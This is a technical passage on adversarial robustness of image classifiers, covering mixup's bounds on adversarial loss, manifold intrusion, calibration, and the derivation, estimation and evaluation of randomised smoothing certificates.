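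3λ²(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + 3(1 − λ)²(yⱼ − f(xⱼ))² + 3(λf(xᵢ) + (1 − λ)f(xⱼ) − f(x̃))².

The last term contains the Jensen gap, the distance between the function and a straight line drawn between its values at the two examples. This gap is zero for every linear function, however steep. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples using only a linear function, so a preference for linearity does not by itself defend against them.

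### The bound on adversarial loss

Zhang, Deng and colleagues nevertheless derive a link to robustness. Take two classes with labels 0 and 1, a linear score w·x, and a predicted probability p(x) given by the logistic function. Centre the inputs so that their mean is zero, and let a be the average of 1 − λ in the version with unmixed labels, which is 1/3 at α = 1. On average, mixup then moves xᵢ a fraction a of the way towards zero. If the classifier is right at xᵢ, this raises the loss, to first order, by

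a |p(xᵢ) − yᵢ| |w·xᵢ|.

The worst change of l2 size η raises it by

η |p(xᵢ) − yᵢ| ‖w‖.

The first-order terms for mixup and the attack are equal when η = a |w·xᵢ| / ‖w‖. At this η, the second-order term for mixup is at least as large as the one for the attack. The approximate mixup loss is therefore an upper bound on the approximate adversarial loss, so lowering the mixup loss in training also limits the adversarial loss.

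The quantity |w·xᵢ| / ‖w‖ is the distance from xᵢ to the decision boundary, so at α = 1 the theorem covers attacks of at most a third of the size needed to change the prediction. It limits how much the loss can grow under these attacks, but it does not show that mixup moves the boundary further away.

A second theorem extends the bound to ReLU networks without bias terms, where the gradient at xᵢ replaces w. Both theorems assume the logistic loss and correct predictions on the training set. A single radius that holds for all examples depends on the smallest cosine between an input and its gradient. In a test with 100 artificial points, this cosine rose from 0.00002 to 0.06 as a network trained. At α = 1, a cosine of 0.06 gives a radius of about 2% of an input's length. Zhang, Deng and colleagues claim protection only against small attacks, which tend to be single-step.

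They also bound the generalisation gap of linear models. The main term grows with the square root of the rank of the input covariance, while the comparable term for a ridge penalty grows with the square root of the number of input values. If CIFAR-10 images lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, the first term would be about 5.5 times smaller than the second.

### Attacks with more than one step

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues attacked 101-layer ImageNet networks using the fast gradient sign method with either one step or ten, changing each pixel value by up to 4. In the black-box tests, the adversarial examples came from a separate network trained without mixup. The table shows error rates.

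| Attack | Without mixup | With mixup |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, one step | 90.7% | 75.2% |
| White-box, ten steps | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Black-box, one step | 57.0% | 46.0% |
| Black-box, ten steps | 57.3% | 40.9% |

Against a one-step white-box attack, mixup raised accuracy from 9.3% to 24.8%. Against a ten-step attack, both networks had almost zero accuracy, and the mixup network left the correct class out of its five highest scores for 95.8% of images, compared with 93.4% for the network trained without mixup. Mixup's gains against black-box attacks may be partly because the source of the attack was more similar to the network trained without mixup.

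In the ALPS experiments of the previous section, mixup made networks more vulnerable to a ten-step attack than ordinary training did. Both experiments are consistent with the theory, which covers only small attacks, and neither supports using mixup alone as a defence. SmoothMix, a training method for smoothed classifiers, combines blending with randomised smoothing, which provides the certificate.

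### Manifold intrusion

A blend of two examples can coincide with a real input of a third class. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) call this manifold intrusion in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*. They show blends of handwritten digits that look like an 8, including one labelled half 1 and half 5. If every real input has exactly one correct label, no classifier can fit both the real example and the blend, so the network underfits.

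A blend's label can conflict with a real example's even with two classes on a line. If class A has examples at −1 and 1 and class B has one at 0, blends of the two A examples cover the whole interval, including 0, and all have the label A. With α = 1 and a network that can fit any function, the average target for A at a point x between 0 and 1 is (1 + 2x)/3, whereas without the A–A blends it would be x. This intrusion therefore moves the boundary from 0.5 to 0.25 and halves B's region. With three A examples at each end, the target becomes (3 + 2x)/5, which is at least 60% everywhere, so B keeps only the point 0.

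*GenLabel* (2022) analyses the same three points with a classifier that has one adjustable boundary, and finds that intrusion shrinks B's region there too. To fix this, it proposes relabelling the blends using generative models.

Exact collisions are rare in high dimensions. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a case in which mixup fails to minimise the empirical risk, but proves that it succeeds under mild conditions on the data. Near collisions, such as the false 8, can still mislead a network that treats similar images alike.

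*Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) proposes reducing intrusion by blending only nearby examples. This may sacrifice much of mixup's benefit, since blending nearest neighbours lost most of its gain on CIFAR-10 in the ablation above. Guo, Mao and Zhang instead train an additional network to choose the range of weights for each blend.

### Calibration depends on the strength of mixing

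Mixup usually makes an overconfident network less confident, and engineers still use it for this purpose. *ADC-RANet* (2026) applies it to networks with several exits. These networks stop computing once they are confident enough, so overconfidence makes them stop too early.

*Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) finds that confidence falls rapidly as the mixing parameter α grows, until the network is underconfident. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) also describes mixup's calibration as highly sensitive to the mixing strength.

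In the ImageNet results of Carratino and colleagues, raising α from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the calibration error from 2.4% to 7.1%, with almost no change in accuracy. According to their analysis, the network has learned to map shrunken inputs to shrunken outputs, so they correct for this at test time by shrinking the input in the same way and expanding the output. At α = 0.5, this reduced the calibration error to 2.8%. On artificially corrupted images, however, the correction raised the error from 7.9% to 11.0%, perhaps because lower confidence suits harder inputs.

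For balanced classes, expanding the output amounts to temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant. The usual version fits this constant on held-out data after training. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this method as a strong baseline that preserves accuracy and takes almost no extra work. It also says that modern networks are often better calibrated than the older ones that motivated much of the research on calibration. Calibration alone is therefore a weak reason to choose mixup.

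### Blending soft labels and teacher outputs

Mixup doesn't need one-hot labels. *MIDAS* (Kawamura, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to video clips of facial expressions. Ten annotators each chose one of seven emotions for every clip, and the label is each emotion's share of the votes. If one clip has eight votes for sad and two for angry, and another has ten for happy, an equal blend of the two is labelled 40% sad, 10% angry and 50% happy.

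| Labels | Accuracy without mixing | Accuracy with mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64.31% | 65.66% |
| Vote shares | 67.27% | 69.16% |

The vote shares contributed more than the mixing, and the two gains were roughly additive. The method also passes each blended label through a softmax. If applied as described, this reduces a unanimous label from 100% to 31%, so some of the gain from mixing may come from heavy label smoothing.

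In knowledge distillation, a small student network learns to match the output probabilities of a larger teacher. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) give blends to both networks, although the teacher never trained on them. On CIFAR-100, the student learned only from the teacher's outputs, without labels.

| Teacher | Student accuracy, no mixup | With mixup | Calibration error, no mixup | With mixup |
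|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 82.83% | 86.30% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.75% | 85.80% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| ResNet152V2 | 81.97% | 84.10% | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 79.63% | 81.10% | 3.1% | 3.6% |

Accuracy improved with every teacher, and calibration improved with all but the weakest. When the two examples were blended about equally (λ near 0.5), the teachers' outputs were far from a proportional mixture of their outputs for the two originals. Medina and colleagues attribute most of this deviation to confusion. The students nevertheless behaved more linearly between examples than their teachers did.

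On ImageNet the gains were smaller. The strongest teacher raised the student's accuracy from 70.1% to 71.6%, and the weakest produced a student with a calibration error of 19.4%. Medina and colleagues also report that distillation with mixup reduced calibration error tenfold relative to an ordinary student. For CIFAR-10, they base this claim on a calibration error of 10.7% for the ordinary student. That figure cannot be right, because the student's accuracy of 96.35% and average confidence of 98.63% allow a calibration error of about 5% at most.

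## Randomised smoothing and its certified radius

Randomised smoothing supplies what label smoothing and mixup lack, a limit on how quickly the prediction can change as the input moves. It starts from a base classifier f, which can be any function that returns a class, and defines the smoothed classifier

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise ε is drawn from N(0, σ²I), as in noise-augmented training. The probability P(f(x + ε) = c) is the share of the vote that class c receives at x. It equals the class indicator of c convolved with the Gaussian kernel, written μ_c(x) as before. Let A be the class with the largest share at x, B the runner-up, and p_A and p_B their shares.

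Suppose, for example, that σ = 0.5 and f classifies 90% of a photograph's noisy copies as a cat and 10% as a dog. The smoothed classifier returns cat, and these shares guarantee that no change with an l2 norm below 0.64 can alter its answer. The noise is far larger, with a typical l2 norm of 0.5 × √3072, or about 28, on a CIFAR-10 image. Cohen and colleagues suggest that such large random changes "drown out" small adversarial ones.

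Early defences of this kind had no guarantees. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) proved the first guarantee in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved a stronger one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*. Cohen and colleagues then found the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone.

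### Overlapping clouds of noise

The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form an identical cloud around x + δ. If δ is short, the clouds overlap heavily, and no classifier can treat them very differently. The total variation distance, TV, between the two clouds is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any region. The inputs for which f returns a given class make up one such region, so no class's share can change by more than TV. At worst A loses this amount and B gains it, so g still returns A at x + δ if

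TV < (p_A − p_B)/2.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) proves this for noise of any distribution. For noise distributed uniformly over a box, the total variation distance is 1 minus the overlap between the two boxes. Zhang and Sun placed the same limit on a convolved indicator.

Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, note that TV has no known closed form for Gaussians in general. Two Gaussians with the same covariance σ²I are an easy exception, and a lemma in *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) shows why. Rotate the axes so that δ points along the first one. The clouds then differ only in their first coordinate, where their densities cross at the midpoint, so

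TV = 2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1.

Substituting this into the condition and solving for ‖δ‖ gives a certified radius of

2σ Φ⁻¹(1/2 + (p_A − p_B)/4).

For the cat photograph, the radius is 2 × 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.7), or about 0.52. The radius cannot exceed 2σΦ⁻¹(0.75), or about 1.35σ, even if the classifier assigns every noisy copy the same class. At σ = 0.5, this maximum is 0.67.

The argument is loose because it allows for a region that is incompatible with the vote. At a distance of 0.52, the region whose probability changes most consists of all points closer to x than to x + δ, and it contains 70% of the first cloud and 30% of the second. The region where f returns cat contains 90% of the first cloud, so it must be a different region, and a region that large cannot lose as much probability.

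### The worst possible base classifier

Among all regions that contain the known fraction p_A of the noisy copies of x, Cohen and colleagues find the one that contains the fewest noisy copies of x + δ. They do this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

Let X be a noisy copy of x and Y a noisy copy of x + δ. At a point z, the density of Y divided by the density of X is

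exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. To collect a fraction p_A of the first cloud while picking up as little of the second as possible, a region should consist of the points with the lowest ratios. These points form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary:

S = {z : δ·(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A)}.

The boundary is perpendicular to δ and lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, so S contains exactly a fraction p_A of the first cloud.

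To prove that no region does worse, let C be the region where f returns A, and let t be the ratio on the boundary of S. The ratio is at most t inside S and more than t outside it. Removing the part that C and S have in common leaves

P(Y ∈ C) − P(Y ∈ S) = P(Y in C but not S) − P(Y in S but not C)

≥ t [P(X in C but not S) − P(X in S but not C)]

= t [P(X ∈ C) − P(X ∈ S)].

The last line is zero if C contains exactly a fraction p_A of the first cloud, and positive if C contains more. The share of A at x + δ is therefore at least P(Y ∈ S), which equals

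Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

For the cat photograph at a distance of 0.52, this is 59%, whereas the total variation argument allowed the share to fall to 50%.

The same reasoning in reverse bounds the runner-up. Its share grows most if its region is a half-space on the far side, in which case it reaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The smoothed classifier keeps returning A as long as A's lowest possible share exceeds B's highest possible share. Since Φ is increasing, this holds whenever ‖δ‖ is less than

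R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the certified radius reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). At σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 when p_A is 90% and 1.16 when p_A is 99%. The radius must grow without limit as p_A approaches 1, because Gaussian noise reaches every part of the input space, so p_A = 1 would mean that f returns A almost everywhere.

With more than two classes, the radius also depends on the runner-up's share. If A has 60% of the vote and no other class has more than 20%, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.27. If a single class has the remaining 40%, the radius is 0.13. Class A doesn't need a majority, since 40% for A and 20% for the runner-up still give a radius of 0.15.

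The proof uses no property of f, which can be a network of any size or even a random function. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), this black-box property is why smoothing applies to any classifier without modification. The formula remains valid if a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B, so the shares can be estimated from a sample.

The formula for the certified radius does not include the number of input values. A fixed l2 radius is a weaker guarantee for a larger image, because the same l2 norm spread over more pixels changes each one less. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. Any smoothed classifier for small images can be applied to images of twice the width and height by first averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the new classifier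 can use twice the noise with the same vote shares, and its certified radius doubles. The larger image has four times as many values, so a uniform change to every pixel has twice the l2 norm, and the doubled radius guarantees robustness to the same size of uniform change as before.

### Tightness and what it assumes

Cohen and colleagues also prove that R cannot be improved given only the noise level σ, a lower bound p_A on the share of A at x, and an upper bound p_B on the share of every other class at x, where p_A + p_B is at most 1. For every δ longer than R, some base classifier satisfies both bounds at that noise level and makes g return a different class at x + δ. One such classifier returns A on the half-space S, B on a half-space on the far side, and the other classes in any gap between them.

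The changes for which the vote shares guarantee the same prediction therefore form exactly an l2 ball. No proof from the same information could extend the guarantee in any direction. But the worst-case classifier depends on δ, and no real network is the worst case in every direction at once, so a particular smoothed classifier may be far more robust than R indicates.

Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case on a line, where f returns class B in a narrow band centred on x and class A everywhere else. With σ = 0.5 and a band reaching 0.26 to each side, B receives 40% of the vote at x and A receives 60%, so R is 0.13. Moving away from the centre of the band can only reduce B's share, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and its true radius is infinite. If f instead has a single boundary 0.13 to the right of x, with A on the left, the vote at x is again 60% to 40%, but the smoothed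 prediction changes at 0.13. A certificate based only on the vote at x must hold for both classifiers, so it cannot exceed 0.13.

More information can distinguish the two classifiers. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) studies the gap between certificates of this kind and a "perfect" certificate computed from complete knowledge of the base classifier. Its framework queries f with other noise distributions while keeping the smoothing noise the same. In the example on the line, noise with σ = 0.1 is enough, because the band classifier returns B for 99% of the copies and the single-boundary classifier returns A for 90%.

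*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses a different kind of knowledge, a limit on the slope of the base classifier's scores. In the worst case, the score jumps from 1 to 0 at the boundary of the half-space. The limit rules out this jump, so the certified radius is larger.

### The second proof: a limit on slope

A function is L-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most L per unit of distance. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same radius from a Lipschitz property. Let h be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let ĥ be its convolution with the Gaussian kernel. Then Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz.

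The proof looks for the steepest possible slope of ĥ at a point where its value is p. In the direction of a unit vector u, the slope is

(1/σ) E[h(x + σZ)(Z·u)],

where Z is standard Gaussian noise. The average value of h is fixed at p, so this expression is largest when h equals 1 where Z·u is highest and 0 elsewhere. The steepest case is again a half-space, and its slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard Gaussian density. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(ĥ) is the slope of ĥ divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The two factors cancel, which leaves at most 1/σ.

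As the input moves a distance r from x, Φ⁻¹(μ_A) falls by at most r/σ and Φ⁻¹(μ_B) rises by at most r/σ. The two cannot meet until 2r/σ equals the gap between them at x, and the r at which this happens is the certified radius. In the cat example, they start at 1.28 and −1.28 and the gap closes by at most 4 per unit of distance, so they cannot meet before a distance of 0.64. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) restates tightness in these terms: for any given share of A above one half, some base function brings the share down to one half at exactly the certified radius.

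This proof also shows that a vote share close to 1 can only fall slowly at first, which is why near-unanimous votes give larger certified radii. At σ = 0.5, the steepest possible slope of a vote share is 0.80 per unit of distance when the share is 50%, 0.35 when it is 90%, and 0.05 when it is 99%.

A constant limit on the slope of the share itself loses this advantage. Salman and colleagues first prove such a limit, √(2/π)/σ, which would certify a radius of only 0.25 for the cat photograph. They state that it gives the same guarantee as the sharper result when the gap between the shares is small, but this is true only if their constant is halved. Halving it is possible because the scores cannot be negative, and it raises the certified radius to 0.50, close to the total variation result.

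Since h can be any score between 0 and 1, the result also applies if the smoothed classifier averages the network's output probabilities instead of counting votes. Averaging can reduce the radius, however. If a two-class network outputs 70% cat for every noisy copy, the vote is unanimous and the radius is infinite, whereas the averaged probability of 70% gives a radius of 0.26 at σ = 0.5.

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, apply the same extension to saliency maps, which score each pixel by its influence on a prediction. If the smoothed scores of two pixels are far enough apart, no change shorter than ρ can reverse their order. The condition is

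Φ(Φ⁻¹(higher score) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ lower score,

which is the formula for R rearranged. Plain averaged scores gave useless guarantees on ImageNet. Levine and colleagues obtained useful ones by setting the highest scores in each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging.

Another family of methods builds the slope limit into the network. Brau and colleagues explain that if every layer has a known Lipschitz constant, the product of these constants is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The gap between the two highest scores then gives a certificate after a single pass through the network. Smoothing leaves the network unrestricted and obtains the limit from the noise.

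### The earlier bounds

Lecuyer and colleagues started from differential privacy, a definition developed to protect individual records in databases. A randomised computation is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the distribution of its output. Lecuyer and colleagues treat an image as a database and its pixels as records. In the notation used above, the definition requires that for every set of outputs T,

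P(f(X) ∈ T) ≤ e^β P(f(Y) ∈ T) + γ,

and the same with X and Y exchanged. The constants β and γ measure the strength of the privacy. Applying the inequality once to A and once to B shows that the prediction stays the same if

p_A > e^(2β) p_B + (1 + e^β)γ.

Once this condition is met, the certificate holds without exception, even though γ resembles a failure probability. By a standard theorem about Gaussian noise, for β up to 1, the inequality holds for every δ of length up to σβ/√(2 log(1.25/γ)). For the cat photograph, the best choice, β ≈ 0.94 and γ ≈ 0.07, certifies a radius of 0.20.

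Li and colleagues replaced this inequality with the Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that has an adjustable order α. Between the two clouds of noise it equals α‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Passing both clouds through the classifier cannot increase it. For the most probable class to change, the divergence between the two output distributions must be at least

−log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), where M = (½(p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)).

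The prediction is therefore safe while α‖δ‖²/(2σ²) is below this value. At α = 2, M is the harmonic mean of the two shares, which is 0.18 for the cat photograph. This gives a radius of 0.505, which rises to 0.516 at the best order, about 1.46. The formula of Li and colleagues reproduces these figures, but the version that Cohen and colleagues reprint has a misplaced exponent.

The table compares the four certificates for two classes at σ = 0.5.

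| Share of the top class | Differential privacy | Rényi divergence | Total variation | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 0.28 | 1.29 | 0.67 | 1.55 |

The Rényi radius is about 80% of the tight one throughout. The total variation radius is almost exact for close votes but soon reaches its maximum. The differential privacy radius can never exceed 0.57σ, mainly because the theorem about Gaussian noise requires β to be at most 1. All four columns describe the same smoothed classifier, so the differences come entirely from the proofs.

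Lecuyer and colleagues also allow the noise to be added at a later layer of the network, if there is a known limit on how much the earlier layers amplify a change in the input. Their method, PixelDP, was the first certified defence to scale to ImageNet.

Divergences remain useful where the tight argument becomes too difficult. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) certify predictions against attackers who alter both the training data and the test input. Their smoothing draws random subsets of the training set and adds noise to the inputs and labels. The density ratio then involves a very large number of possible subsets, so they instead bound divergences for each part of the process and combine them. One measure they use is the hockey-stick divergence, which is the smallest γ that satisfies the privacy inequality for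 a given β. Rose and Oprea note that these divergences characterise tight certificates, so the looseness of the original privacy bound is not inherent in the approach.

### What the certificate covers

A constant classifier shows that a prediction can be certified as robust and still be wrong. If f returns "cat" for every input, the vote is unanimous everywhere, so the certified radius is infinite. The certificate is valid because the prediction never changes. On CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the test images are cats, this classifier has a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius. The other 90% of images also have valid certificates, but for the wrong class.

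This trivial classifier is also a useful baseline. According to figures that Salman and colleagues compiled, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 22% at a radius of 1 and 7% at a radius of 2, where always returning "cat" would have done better.

Smoothing does not change the predictions of a two-class linear classifier. A Gaussian centred at x has more than half of its probability on x's side of the decision boundary, so g and f agree at every input. If x is at distance d from the boundary, the top class has probability Φ(d/σ), and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(Φ(d/σ)) = d. This is the largest radius that can be certified, because a perturbation just longer than d can change the prediction.

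The noise level does not affect the radius here. For d = 0.64, the top class receives 99.5% of the vote at σ = 0.25, 90% at σ = 0.5 and 74% at σ = 1, and the radius is 0.64 each time. More noise increases the factor σ in the formula but also makes the vote closer, so whether the radius grows depends on how consistently the base classifier predicts the top class under the extra noise.

For most networks g and f differ, and the guarantee concerns only g. Consider a base classifier on a line that returns B between 0.10 and 0.12 and A everywhere else. At x = 0 with σ = 0.5, A receives 98.4% of the vote, and the certified radius is 1.08. At x = 0.11, which is within that radius, f returns B, while g still returns A with a certified radius of 1.07. Computing a certificate and then running the base network once on the clean image therefore gives no guarantee, so the deployed system has to return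 the result of the vote.

The received input may already contain an attacker's change, but the certificate is still useful because distance is symmetric. If the radius at the received input is 0.64 and the attacker could change the original by at most 0.5, then the original lies inside the certified ball, and g would have given it the same class. A system can therefore reject any prediction whose radius does not exceed the attacker's assumed limit. Lecuyer and colleagues propose this use and one other, which is to measure certified accuracy on a labelled test set.

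## Estimating the certificate by sampling

The radius formula depends on the vote shares p_A and p_B, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate them by classifying a finite number of noisy copies. Their PREDICT algorithm returns only a class, while CERTIFY returns a class and a radius. Either may abstain and give no answer. The chance of a wrong answer is at most α, which the user sets in advance, usually to 0.001.

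### Prediction and abstention

PREDICT classifies n noisy copies of the input, counts the votes for each class, and compares the two classes with the most votes. If these two classes were equally likely, their votes would split like tosses of a fair coin. PREDICT returns the leading class if a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven with probability at most α, and otherwise it abstains. With 100 votes shared between the two classes and α = 0.001, the leader needs at least 67.

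Using fewer copies therefore increases abstentions without changing the limit on errors. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet at σ = 0.25.

| Noisy copies | Correct class | Wrong class | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Nearly all the wrong answers are mistakes of the smoothed classifier itself, so more samples cannot correct them. Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 raised the time per image from 0.15 to 15 seconds and reduced abstentions by 11 percentage points, but only 4 of those points became correct answers.

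An attacker can exploit abstention with a change slightly shorter than the certified radius, which cannot alter the smoothed classifier's class but can bring the vote close to a tie. For the cat photograph in the previous section, with a radius of 0.64, the cat's share could fall to 59% at a distance of 0.52. PREDICT with 100 copies would then abstain more than nine times in ten. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the leading class keeps a clear margin.

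### Certification with two samples

CERTIFY has four steps, given here with the usual sample sizes:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and select the class with the most votes.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the selected class.
3. Compute a lower bound p on that class's true share, which holds with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If p is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

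Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, p. If k of the n copies voted for the class, any true share below p would produce k or more votes with probability at most α. Suppose 90% of the 100,000 copies of the cat photograph vote for cat. The bound is then 89.7%, and at σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.63, compared with 0.64 for a true share of 90%. If the same proportion came from 1,000 copies, the bound would be 86.7% and the radius 0.56.

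The two samples must be separate because the leading class in a sample may lead by luck. Suppose two classes each have exactly half of the vote. For a class chosen in advance, the bound exceeds one half with probability at most α. If the same sample were used to select the leader and measure its share, a high count by chance for either class would produce a false certificate, so the failure probability could reach 2α. A fresh sample keeps this probability at most α because the choice of class cannot depend on the votes used to measure its share. If step 1 selects the wrong class, CERTIFY abstains with probability at least 1 − α, since a class that is not the true leader has at most half of the vote.

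The failure probability α covers only the random noise in one run on one input. If the bound holds, the certificate is valid for every change to the input within the radius. At α = 0.001, a test set of 10,000 images may contain about ten false certificates. Running CERTIFY ten times on one image and keeping the largest radius raises the possible failure rate for that image to about 1%.

In step 4, CERTIFY assumes that a single runner-up receives all the remaining votes. Cohen and colleagues found that this is usually close to the truth. When it isn't, CERTIFY underestimates robustness. For example, it abstains when the top class has 40% of the vote and the runner-up has 20%, even though the certified radius is positive. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that bounding the runner-up separately is more accurate, especially at high noise levels, where the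 votes spread over more classes.

Clopper–Pearson bounds apply to votes, so a classifier that averages scores between 0 and 1 needs a different bound. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, use the empirical Bernstein inequality. With probability at least 1 − α, the true average is no further below the sample average than

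√(2S log(2/α)/n) + 7 log(2/α)/(3(n − 1)),

where S is the sample variance of the scores. If a score is L-Lipschitz, its variance under the noise is at most σ²L², so a base classifier with gentler slopes needs fewer samples. For L = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the variance is at most 0.01. With 100,000 copies, a sample variance of 0.01 gives a margin of 0.0014, compared with 0.0059 from Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance.

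### The ceiling on the radius

Even a unanimous vote cannot prove that the true share is 100%. If all n copies agree, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is α^(1/n), so the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). At α = 0.001, this gives the following limits.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on the share | Largest radius | At σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
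| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of samples adds less to the largest certifiable radius than the one before. Raising σ increases this radius with much less computation, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

With 100,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. At that speed, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take about 42 hours, and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 64 days. They therefore certified only 500 ImageNet images.

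### Certified accuracy curves

A certified accuracy curve plots certified accuracy, measured with CERTIFY, against the radius r. Its value at r = 0 is the accuracy of the smoothed classifier, with abstentions counted as errors. The curve falls as r increases and drops to zero at the sampling ceiling.

The table shows the ImageNet results that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019 for a 50-layer network trained on noisy images.

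| σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The best certified accuracies are 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, but no single classifier achieves all four. Certifying any images at radius 2.0 required σ = 1, which lowered the accuracy at r = 0 from 67% to 44%. A summary table in the paper attributes the 19% to σ = 0.5, which cannot be right because the largest certifiable radius at that σ is 1.91.

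These figures are approximate, since each certificate may be false with probability α. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction. If a is the measured certified accuracy on m images, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy on those images is at least

(a − α − √(2α(1 − α) log(1/ρ)/m) − log(1/ρ)/(3m)) / (1 − α).

For a = 49%, m = 500 and ρ = 1%, this is 48.2%. The small number of test images matters more, because it gives the 49% a standard error of 2.2 percentage points as an estimate for all of ImageNet.

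### Average certified radius

Many papers summarise the certified accuracy curve in one number, the average certified radius (ACR), which equals the area under the curve. ACR is the mean certified radius over the test set, counting a wrong prediction or an abstention as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 13 conference papers published between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customised the base model and claimed the best results so far, seven on the basis of ACR alone.

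Sun and colleagues object that a classifier can raise its ACR by being extremely stable on easy images. The radius grows steeply as the vote becomes unanimous, so raising the top class's share from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much to the radius as raising it from 0% to 76%. Raising it from 10% to 45% adds nothing, because CERTIFY abstains in both cases.

They illustrate this with two equally common classes at σ = 1. One classifier always returns the same class, so it is wrong on half the inputs. The other gives the correct class 90% of the vote on every input. The number of samples determines which classifier has the higher ACR.

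| Noisy copies | ACR, always the same class | ACR, 90% of the vote everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The constant classifier still has a higher ACR than the classifier that is always right when more than 200 copies are used. At 100,000 copies, the same formulas give an ACR of 1.91 for the constant classifier and 1.26 for the one that is always right.

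To show that real training methods benefit from the same effect, Sun and colleagues tried to raise ACR by concentrating on easy images. Starting from ordinary training on Gaussian noise, they discarded images that were still hard for the network after a warm-up period, sampled the easiest ones more often, and searched for noise of the same length that would cause an error. The table compares the result on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 with plain noise training and with CAT-RS, the previous best method by ACR.

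| Training | ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
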